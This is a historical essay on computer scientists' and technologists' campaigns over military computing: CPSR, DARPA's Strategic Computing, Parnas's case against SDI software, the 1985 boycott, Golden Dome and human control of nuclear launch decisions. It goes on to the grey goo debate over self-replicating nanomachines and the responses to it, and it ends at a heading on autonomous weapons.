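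Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) was a good place to start Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Xerox paid for the research, so computer scientists there did not have to depend on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). PARC's managers neither supported nor threatened the activists. Elsewhere, some members lost opportunities because of the military's influence over research money, and a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth.

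The founders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility modelled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had local chapters and used its members' professional knowledge to argue against nuclear war. They disagreed about what their argument should be. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at PARC, often led discussions of whether to call automated warfare wrong or unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on what computers could not do, and the group's early publications mostly took his approach. This gave members an authority that their moral opinions alone would not have had. But the government could answer a technical objection by promising better technology, and that promise would not have met Joseph Weizenbaum's objection, which was moral.

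### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA's *Strategic Computing* set out a plan for a new generation of intelligent machines. It put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, starting with $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. The first three applications would be a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help the crew of a combat aircraft, and a system to help manage battles for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. DARPA also imagined completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles that could carry out attacks.

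To explain why the armed forces needed such machines, the planners described a radar failure in a recent war. A computer-controlled radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that suddenly split up in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the troops could not make it themselves. Programmers had to recreate the problem at home, write the fix and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt without this delay.

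The planners thought that speed would matter even more in a defence against nuclear missiles. People would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, even though the decisions would be very complex and the situation unpredictable.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman assessed DARPA's plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Because they considered this a fundamental limit on reliability, they opposed using AI for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. DARPA had proposed adaptive machines to handle unexpected events, but the designers of such a machine must still anticipate roughly what kinds of events it will meet.

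This objection applies most strongly to missile defence. It applies less to a self-driving supply truck, which can stop when it meets something unfamiliar and wait for someone to retrieve it. Many computer scientists, including some at PARC, supported Strategic Computing because they thought it could transform their field for generations. CPSR's leaders also thought it could, but they feared this because the military would choose the direction.

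### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Its planners expected to attack missiles in at least three stages. The first would last a few minutes, while the rocket engines burned. The warheads and decoys would then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, after which the defence might have only 40 seconds to stop the remaining warheads. Computers would have to find the targets, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to them and check which shots had worked.

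*Star Wars*, a chapter about computer scientists' professional responsibility, quotes an estimate from *Science* in April 1985 that SDI would require up to 100 million lines of error-free code. SDI's supporters could easily attack that claim, since large programs contain errors and people still use them successfully.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned on 28 June 1985 from a panel that advised the SDI Organization on computing for battle management. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general. He enclosed eight short essays with his resignation letter and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The New York Times (1985) reported his view that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president they had "no technological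 magic".

Parnas began by explaining why software is less reliable than most other engineering products. Bridges and amplifiers mostly behave continuously, so a small change in load or signal causes a small change in the result. An engineer who is unsure of the load can make the beams thicker. In a program, one wrong character may do nothing or may stop the whole system, and programmers have no equivalent of thicker beams. Testing every case is also impossible. A program whose behaviour depends on only 50 yes-or-no conditions has about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take some 36 years to test at a million a second.

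Programmers cope with this by trial and error, and Parnas argued that missile defence would deprive them of the means:

- **Requirements.** The software must recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics nobody can know for certain before the battle. Programmers have to make assumptions about the targets when they choose how to filter noise or how often to take a reading, and the enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day.
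- **Testing.** Even a minor change to an aircraft's software needs tests on the ground and in flight, under conditions close to battle, and errors still turn up in combat. Nobody can stage a full nuclear attack to test a missile defence.
- **Repair.** Military programmers correct software in the field. Parnas mentioned helicopters carrying programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile attack would be over before anyone could find a mistake.
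- **Damage.** Systems that keep working when parts fail do so because their designers can predict the likely failures, because the failures are rare and unrelated, and because there is spare capacity and some tolerance for delay. An enemy attacking the system would remove all these advantages.

DARPA's radar story illustrates the third point very well, because the programmers in that war had several days.

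Parnas did not expect new research to help. He found that AI programs built from experts' rules of thumb worked on obvious cases and failed unpredictably on others, and he doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy. The only programs he had seen mathematically proved correct had fewer than 500 lines. Such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody could write one for this system. He said he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and did not think 20 years of research would change that.

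His argument about testing is the strongest. The argument about requirements is weaker, because an enemy can disguise a warhead but cannot change the laws that govern its path. Nobody has tested a full-scale nuclear attack either, but governments have more reason to trust their missiles, because the Air Force can test them one at a time and an attack can succeed even if many fail. A defence of whole cities has to work almost every time against an opponent trying to confuse it.

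### The case for a looser system

The rest of Parnas's panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported its findings in *Summer Study 1985* in December 1985. The group concluded that industry could develop adequate software within several years. It did not treat this as easy, and called battle management and communications the "paramount" problem of strategic defence. It also thanked Parnas, among others, for his help.

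The panel thought earlier planners had made the software too hard to write by designing the weapons and sensors first and leaving programmers to make them work together. It preferred a system whose parts needed little coordination. If each group of weapons could fight mostly by itself, its program would be simpler, and the loss of one group would not disable the others. Engineers could also test a small part and infer how the whole system would perform.

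The panel also had a more modest goal than Reagan. It thought a defence deployed in the 1990s might stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, though it did not expect any such defence to be nearly perfect. It thought a better system might let the United States stop depending solely on the threat of retaliation by 2000–2010.

Panel members Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz defended the panel's position against Parnas and Weizenbaum in a debate at MIT on 21 October 1985. The debate, which CPSR's Boston chapter helped to organise, was about whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Bowyer (2002) built a teaching module for computing students around it.

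The two sides were partly arguing about different systems. A defence that stops some missiles may well worry an attacker even if its owner cannot rely on it, so the panel may have been right about its more modest goal. But the owner would still need nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Parnas was right that such a defence would not achieve Reagan's announced goal of making those weapons obsolete.

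In a 1987 article Parnas also attacked the idea that SDI's weapons could work almost independently. He argued that each station would need data from others to tell warheads from decoys, and that even the program for one station would be huge. He doubted a calculation some SDI supporters used, in which each of three layers stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it, so only 10 out of 10,000 get through. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the decoys that fool the first layer also fool the other two, as many as 1,000 warheads could get through. Parnas added that nobody had good grounds for the 90 per cent figure.

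The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, largely agreed with him in 1988. It expected questions about the software's dependability to remain unresolved however long engineers worked on it, and it saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Its finding carried particular weight because the office worked for both parties and had not campaigned against SDI.

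### The boycott

Academics were already arguing about SDI money when Parnas resigned. In spring 1985 the SDI Organization began recruiting academic researchers and received about 3,000 inquiries. According to Physics Today, David Wright, a young physicist at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign in May against accepting the grants. John Kogut and others at the University of Illinois organised a similar petition, and the two campaigns merged.

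The pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and committed signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Its political reason for refusing was that participation by well-known universities would lend the programme respectability just when its managers wanted more support in Congress.

Physics Today reported that by 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to boycott the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and that the organisers claimed majorities in 59 physics departments. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. The number of signatories later approached 7,000. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, said the main reason for the boycott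 was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection.

Wiener never attempted a refusal on this scale, but many of the signers gave up little by refusing. Physicists at leading universities could usually get money elsewhere, and some would never have applied to SDI. Companies and government laboratories did most of the work, and the critics tried to reach people there too. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) expressed the serious concerns of scientists and engineers who worked, or had worked, in government and industrial laboratories. The signers included Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Robert Wilson, both of Bell Laboratories.

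Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once directed DARPA's predecessor, was deeply worried about SDI's goals but disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressing colleagues to refuse it. The pledge bound only its signatories, so "violates" seems too strong. But a young physicist without a permanent post might well hesitate to apply for SDI money if most senior people in the department had publicly condemned it. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told Physics Today he believed they had realised a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

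Officials conceded little to the protesters. Physics Today reported that George Shultz, the secretary of state, criticised brilliant scientists for promoting political ideas that were "neither responsible nor particularly brilliant". In 1986 the Pentagon's head of research, Donald Hicks, said he was not interested in giving the department's money to people who spoke out against its aims. MIT's president, Paul Gray, was willing to let professors accept SDI grants but complained that the government was using their participation to suggest that the university endorsed the programme.

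### How much the critics achieved

Congress funded SDI throughout the 1980s, though it regularly gave Reagan less than he asked for. The programme cost about $22 billion over eight years, by one estimate that Finn and DuPont cite, and never produced the shield he had described. In May 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the Clinton administration renamed the SDI Organization and shifted its focus to shorter-range missiles. Strategic Computing ended the same year. DARPA had spent about $1 billion on it without producing the general machine intelligence its planners wanted.

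It would be hard to show that the software critics caused any of this. Cost, disappointing weapons research and the end of the Cold War would probably have stopped the full system anyway. Finn and DuPont call CPSR's impact significant, but most of their evidence concerns how it shaped later ideas of responsible computing. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American and Soviet scientists helped to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev that his country could counter SDI cheaply, so he did not need to build a similar system or let SDI hold up every arms agreement.

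Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of these debates, suggests why computer scientists found it harder to speak with authority than physicists did. In *Speaking as scientists*, she finds that physicists described missile defence as a set of simple systems governed by physical laws, while computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them. A physicist can calculate how much power a laser needs to burn through a missile, but Parnas could appeal only to experience with earlier programs, and his opponents could say that the next one would be different. In *Discursive Choices*, Slayton argues that the boycotters challenged military research at universities while speaking in ways that fitted existing scientific institutions. Speaking this way may have helped them recruit cautious colleagues, but it also limited how much they could ask them to change.

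CPSR's focus soon shifted. It had 21 chapters and about 3,100 paying members at its peak in 1988–89, but membership and foundation grants fell as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation gave it $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. CPSR became better known for its work on privacy and free speech, and dissolved in 2013.

The failure of a much smaller defence system later gave Parnas some support. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for a tenth was wrong by about one ten-millionth of a second. After the computer had run continuously for 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second. The missile travelled more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong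 place. The Army had already corrected the program, but the new version did not reach Dhahran until the next day. R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, a report on a talk by Slayton, also blames Patriot software for two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war.

### Golden Dome and AI in nuclear command

The argument over missile defence resumed in January 2025, when President Trump ordered work on a system to protect the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. Like SDI, it includes weapons in orbit. Early that year a panel of the American Physical Society found that stopping even a small salvo of missiles from space would take thousands of interceptors, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. This is the kind of physicists' argument Slayton described, based on numbers that others can check. Software has had a smaller part in the new dispute,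 and there is no known university boycott comparable to the one in 1985. Wright and Gronlund went on to work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which still opposes such systems.

Parnas's objections still apply to Golden Dome, though some are weaker now. Computers are vastly faster, and engineers have since tested interceptors against single targets many times. But they still cannot test against a full attack by an enemy with unfamiliar decoys. Systems that learn from examples may recognise targets that no programmer could describe, but, like Wiener's missile machine, they have no real nuclear wars to learn from.

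In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists renewed the warning about launch decisions the following July. Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago, where Franck's committee had written its report 80 years earlier, and called on nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control as they adopt AI. American commanders say they want AI to sort information faster but will leave the decision to a person.

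That is close to the assurance Brown gave Carter in 1980. Brown's safeguards worked because the officers could check a computer's message against satellites and radars that did not depend on it. If one AI system combines all the sensor readings into a single conclusion, the person making the decision may have nothing separate to check it against.

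## Nanotechnology and the fear of unstoppable replicators

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at MIT, described factories smaller than a living cell that would make products by putting molecules together a few atoms at a time. He called this nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Nobody knew how to build such factories, but most of the book is hopeful about them, because they might cure diseases and make almost anything cheaply. Some of them could also copy themselves, however, and Drexler warned that the wrong kind might destroy life on Earth.

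### Drexler's assembler

Drexler called his basic machine an assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description of a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which presses each one against the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction fixes it in place. The instructions are on a tape, a long molecule with bumps that work like the holes in punched paper. A reader behind the box turns the pattern of bumps into movements. If the tape describes the assembler itself, the machine is a molecular-scale version of von Neumann's constructor.

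Drexler expected an assembler to be fast because a very short arm can move back and forth very quickly. He wrote that a million movements a second would be sluggish, like a human arm moving once a minute. He estimated that a complete replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as some bacteria take.

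Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. Because every copy also starts copying, the number of machines doubles in each period and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. The original machine working alone would make only 36 copies. If the machines were mostly carbon, all 69 billion would together weigh little more than a milligram. After another 30 doublings, less than a day from the start, they would weigh more than a ton. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals in their bottle did not run out long before then.

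Eric Drexler feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People interested in nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name was a reminder that something able to displace all life might be less interesting than a weed.

Retellings soon left out the bottle. A columnist in the home-computing magazine Compute! (October 1987) told readers that the first replicator would build its offspring "using air or mud" and that there would be 68 billion replicators after ten hours.

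### What the doubling leaves out

Drexler's calculation assumes that every new replicator finds materials and energy at once, gets rid of its heat and makes a perfect copy. Even rare copying errors could greatly slow the growth. Suppose the arm misplaces one atom in a billion and any misplaced atom ruins the copy. Only about 37 per cent of billion-atom copies would work, so each round would multiply the population by 1.37 instead of 2. After 36 rounds there would be about 80,000 replicators, instead of the 69 billion that perfect copying would produce. A good designer would make the machine tolerate most flaws, but the machine's offspring could then inherit them.

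Robert Freitas, who had edited NASA's study of self-reproducing factories on the Moon, worked out the other limits. By 2000 he worked for Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) began with a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, one that had 70 million atoms and copied itself every 100 seconds. Unchecked, its descendants could consume all the living matter on Earth, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, in roughly two hours.

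Replicators would first have to reach the living matter they consumed. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the globe from one place. This would slow an accidental spread, but a determined attacker could release them at a million places and cut the time to 40 minutes. Materials might also run short. Sulphur made up between 4 and 8 per cent of the nanomachine designs Freitas examined but only 0.2 per cent of the human body, which he used as a sample of living matter. The shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower, unless the designer found a substitute.

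Heat was the most severe limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would use 100 million joules, about as much energy as burning six kilograms of sugar releases, and that all of it would end up as heat. For the whole biosphere this comes to about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. If it warmed by 4°C, it would shed about 10¹⁶ extra joules every second, so the replicators would need

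5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

The replicators could work faster by heating the planet more. But even if the average surface temperature reached the boiling point of water, which would start to cook the biomass they feed on, they would need about twelve days. The two-hour catastrophe is therefore impossible for machines that use this much energy. Machines a thousand times more efficient would avoid most of this limit, but Freitas knew of no design for such machines.

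Freitas concluded that with careful monitoring, people could detect every kind of outbreak he had examined in time to respond. But by his own figures, airborne replicators living on sunlight and carbon dioxide could block out the sun in two days, with only three and a half hours between the first detectable dimming and complete darkness. He proposed clearing the air with fine nets carried by some 4 × 10²² defensive robots, dropped in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites. Physical limits would slow the replicators, but someone would still have to build and distribute all the robots beforehand.

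Readers on an internet mailing list saw both the value and the weakness of Freitas's paper. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) raised several concerns but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them. In a reply headed *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, another contributor argued that armies would use nanotechnology to make better aircraft and more nuclear weapons long before anyone could attack the biosphere, so people would have to survive that arms race first.

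### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy reached a much larger audience in the same month. He was the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the software that connected universities to the early Internet. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which predicted that people would merge with intelligent robots. The following summer a physicist told Joy that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy had stopped worrying about assemblers because other physicists had doubted they would work, but he now thought the breakthrough needed to build them was likely within 20 years.

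Joy's (2000) *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the atomic bomb. "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many", he wrote. Building a bomb had also required rare materials, closely guarded information and, usually, a state. He expected small groups or even individuals to be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing these technologies for profit and had little reason to publicise the dangers.

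Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the biosphere, in which small machines would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might attack the biosphere itself, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought shields against dangerous organisms or robots would take too long to develop and would be at least as risky as the threats they were meant to stop. He therefore argued for relinquishment, which meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, to do so, limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

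Joy's model was the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme unilaterally because it understood that once it had made such weapons, others could copy them cheaply. Governments had then agreed to the 1972 convention. Joy admitted that commercial research would be much harder to check, since inspectors would need access to companies' secrets and people would lose some privacy. Scientists would also have to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He wrote that he himself would be obliged to stop his work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

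The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor precedent for enforcing the limits Joy proposed, because it had no system of inspection and the Soviet Union had broken it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. Joy also treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem, though they are very different. Bacteria already replicate, and small laboratories were already altering them, so his argument that individuals could misuse these technologies was strong for genetics. For nanotechnology it was a guess, since nobody knew whether an assembler could be built in a garage or would require an effort like the Manhattan Project.

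### Institutions, and the problem of cheats

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had described the technology but overlooked the society around it. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) called this tunnel vision. They recalled a physicist who had promised in 1940 that families would soon have nuclear-powered homes and cars. He had assumed that only details remained to be worked out, and he had left out costs, regulators and protesters.

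Brown and Duguid's best example was genetically modified crops. The industry looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and shoppers in many countries turned against it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with crops that StarLink contaminated. Brown and Duguid also argued that every replicator depends on its surroundings for food and tolerable conditions, and that people can organise to change those conditions, as they did when they built sewers and tracked infectious diseases. They wanted new institutions to do this for new technologies, and pointed out that laboratories already monitor their rivals.

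The StarLink case only partly supports Brown and Duguid. Fear of a similar bill would make most companies careful, but it would not deter a terrorist. The industry also paid for its mistake after the maize had spread, which is acceptable only if the damage is not catastrophic. Brown and Duguid were right that getting from a computer simulation to a working assembler would take far longer than Joy thought, but they were wrong to be just as confident that machines would remain very poor at conversation for a long time. They had shown that simple forecasts often fail, but they had not identified which ones would.

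Others accepted the danger but objected that nobody could enforce relinquishment. Kurzweil argued in Communications of the ACM that nanotechnology came from a general trend towards smaller devices, spread over many projects with different goals. He said that abandoning the whole field would drive the research underground and leave the least responsible people with all the expertise. Freitas and Merkle added that a ban would slow the people working on defences more than the people who broke it. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. The example is weak, because the ban did not cover governments and the German missiles came from an enormous state programme.

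The objection that a country could secretly break a ban is stronger for replicators than for most weapons. Unlike a hidden stock of nuclear warheads, a single hardy replicator could multiply until the environment could feed no more. This also weakens the case for allowing the research, since one careless laboratory among a thousand responsible ones would be enough to release a replicator. Whether a ban helps therefore depends on how many people could build one without help from an open research programme.

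The two sides were closer than their language suggests. Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained relinquishment", which would prohibit machines able to replicate in nature but allow the rest of nanotechnology. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological replicators that could forage for themselves. Joy continued to argue with Freitas about defences, which Joy thought too dangerous to use. But by late 2003 he was saying that people should try to "give the good guys a head start", a more moderate position than asking everyone to stop.

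### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler and his colleagues had already begun to write rules for developing nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare people for the technology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), the participants were still debating whether their draft was ready when Joy's article appeared. They invited Joy to a session that May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Foresight posted a revised version online soon afterwards.

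The participants took the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA as their precedent. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped with the drafting, reproduce the central rule: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The designer was to build this inability into the machine in several ways:

- **Special food.** The replicator would depend on a fuel or a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so an escaped one would starve.
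- **Broadcast instructions.** The machine would carry no complete plan of itself. It would receive each step from a central transmitter, and copying would stop when the transmitter did.
- **Scrambled plans.** If the machine did carry a plan, the designer would encrypt it so that any copying error turned the whole plan into nonsense. A small error could then not produce a slightly different machine that still worked.
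- **Expiry dates and records.** Machines would stop working on a set date, and each replicating system would leave a trail that inspectors could follow.

The first of these resembles the weakened bacteria that biologists bred after 1975. The third deals with Edward Moore's worry in 1956 that his artificial plants might evolve. Together they address most fears of an accident. They do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who understands the design can leave the safeguards out. Jacobstein acknowledged this, and also warned that a 99.99 per cent effective ban could leave the technology with the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

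The guidelines had a more basic weakness as regulation, because no laboratory was close to making a replicator. Foresight also had no grants to withhold, unlike the National Institutes of Health. Zyvex became the first company to endorse the principles, but Jacobstein admits that explicitly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation made acceptance difficult. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later.

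### Drexler and Smalley

Many chemists doubted that assemblers were possible. Their best-known spokesman was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Assemblers would be useful only if they made more assemblers, so he took the fear of replicators seriously enough to ask whether anyone could build one.

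The chemist Richard Smalley thought that self-replicating machines that build things atom by atom were impossible, for two reasons. An atom forming a bond interacts with several neighbours at once, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would not always come off in the right place.

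Drexler and several colleagues answered that he had never proposed such fingers. The arm he proposed would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, much as an enzyme brings molecules together. Ribosomes in cells already build proteins in the order that genetic instructions specify, so programmed assembly from molecular parts is possible.

The two men continued their debate in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but pointed out that enzymes mostly work in water and that no known enzyme makes steel or a silicon chip. Drexler replied that his machines would use hard, dry parts and need not imitate cells. Smalley said that this brought back the problem of fingers, and accused Drexler and his circle of frightening children with a monster that could never exist.

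Smalley and Drexler were each strongest where the other had overreached. Smalley had raised serious difficulties but called them impossibilities, and Drexler had relied on calculations where he needed an experiment. The physicist Richard Jones points out in *What biology does and doesn't prove about nanotechnology* that sophisticated nanoscale machines must be possible because biology is full of them. This rules out any general claim that molecules cannot build complicated things. But Jones also thought that radical nanotechnology might turn out differently from how its advocates had described it. A bacterium does not show that a dry, rigid machine can make nearly any product, or survive outdoors using whatever material it finds.

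Drexler had by then also changed his mind about whether manufacturing needed small free-living replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that it did not. In passages that Freitas and Merkle quote, they proposed a nanofactory, in which tiny machines stay fixed in place and pass parts along to larger ones. One factory could make the parts for a second, so output could still grow quickly, but a machine taken out of the factory would do nothing. According to Phoenix's centre, a grey goo device would also need a way to move, a protective shell, a complete plan of itself, and the ability to turn random chemicals into usable ones. Nobody would combine all of these in one tiny device by accident.

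Drexler and Phoenix wrote that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They were more worried about weapons that nanofactories could mass-produce, because armies would want them. Their argument rules out the accident that had made Drexler's book notorious, provided that manufacturers choose the safer design. Deliberate misuse would still be possible, though they thought it would be very difficult and bring little benefit.

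### A moratorium, a prince and a report

By then the fear no longer depended on Drexler. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory, was a bestseller at the end of 2002.

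One of those groups was the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation known for its campaign against seeds engineered to be sterile. In *The Big Down*, a report of January 2003, it asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as the very fine particles that companies were already putting into sunscreens, until they had studied the effects on health and the environment. This demand was narrower than the moratorium on all nanotechnology research that Hughes says the group called for. The group also discussed grey goo, but thought engineered living things, or "green goo", might become a problem sooner.

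The ETC Group had a stronger case against nanoparticles than against replicators. A substance can behave differently when its particles are extremely small, and some might pass from the lungs into the blood. Workers were already handling these particles, but toxicologists had tested very few of them. Berg's committee had asked for a pause on similar grounds, but its members would have to stop their own work, whereas the ETC Group was asking others to stop. No government agreed to the group's request.

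In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles had read the group's work and feared that grey goo might destroy the world. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In July 2004 the prince wrote in a newspaper that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and regarded planet-eating robots as science fiction. He was worried about untested materials, and mentioned thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

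The two academies reported later that month. They found no evidence that anyone would make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and moved the subject to an annex. They saw no case for a general moratorium, but recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that nobody deliberately release free particles into the environment until researchers knew more. In a survey for the report, only 29 per cent of British people said they had heard of nanotechnology, so the panic in the newspapers had probably not reached most of the public.

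The government accepted much of this advice but did not provide the dedicated research centre the academies had asked for. In 2007 its own science advisers criticised it for doing too little research on safety. The ETC Group did not get its moratorium, but it helped move official attention to a danger that scientists could measure.

### How officials set the replicator aside

President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay. Its managers defined nanotechnology as work on things between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, which included much of what chemists and materials scientists were already doing. Jacobstein remarked that, by size alone, most of chemistry would qualify. Drexler had used the word for something much more specific, but it was now the name of a programme that had little place for assemblers.

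Congress gave the initiative a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003 and which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Foresight's president and Kurzweil had testified before a House committee, and the bill that the House passed in May called for a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, their release, encryption and defences against them. Freitas and Merkle complain that the final Act required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Their disappointment with that study was reasonable, because chemists had long known that molecules can arrange themselves, as soap does in a bubble. But the Act also kept a study of responsible development, and listed self-replicating machines and their release into the environment among its topics.

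The National Research Council published the required review in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. Its committee confirmed that self-assembly could make fairly simple materials and devices, but neither endorsed Drexler's kind of manufacturing nor called it impossible. The committee found that people could calculate how such systems might perform but could not reliably predict their speed, error rates or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the calculations to real systems. On safety, it concentrated on the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment.

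Drexler's doubling calculation depends on speed and errors, and Freitas's 20-month estimate depends on energy efficiency. The committee's finding therefore undermined confident predictions on both sides. It was also a better reason to give replicators low priority than Smalley's claim that they could not exist.

The historian Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2013), explains why officials had preferred the stronger claim. Drexler helped make nanotechnology exciting to politicians and investors by combining a picture of the future with technical work and constant promotion. Once the field had large public budgets, that picture became a liability. The field's new leaders still promised an industrial revolution, and officials at the National Science Foundation forecast a market worth $1 trillion within about 15 years. But they distanced themselves from Drexler and his replicators because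 they remembered how public opposition had held back genetically modified crops, and did not want fear of grey goo to hold back nanotechnology.

Nanoparticles were an easier subject than replicators. Officials could regulate nanoparticles without deciding whether Drexler was right about self-replicating machines. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes nanoparticle safety as the one issue on which a broad consensus was forming, since environmentalists, consumer groups and companies all had reasons to want it studied.

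American agencies later spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology but very little on assemblers, and nobody has yet built one of the kind Drexler described. Joy got much of what he had asked for on nanotechnology. But officials withheld the money because they doubted that assemblers would work and disliked the publicity, not because they had judged the knowledge too dangerous. A convincing experiment could remove their doubts, and no treaty or law would then prevent the work.

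## Roboticists' campaign against autonomous weapons

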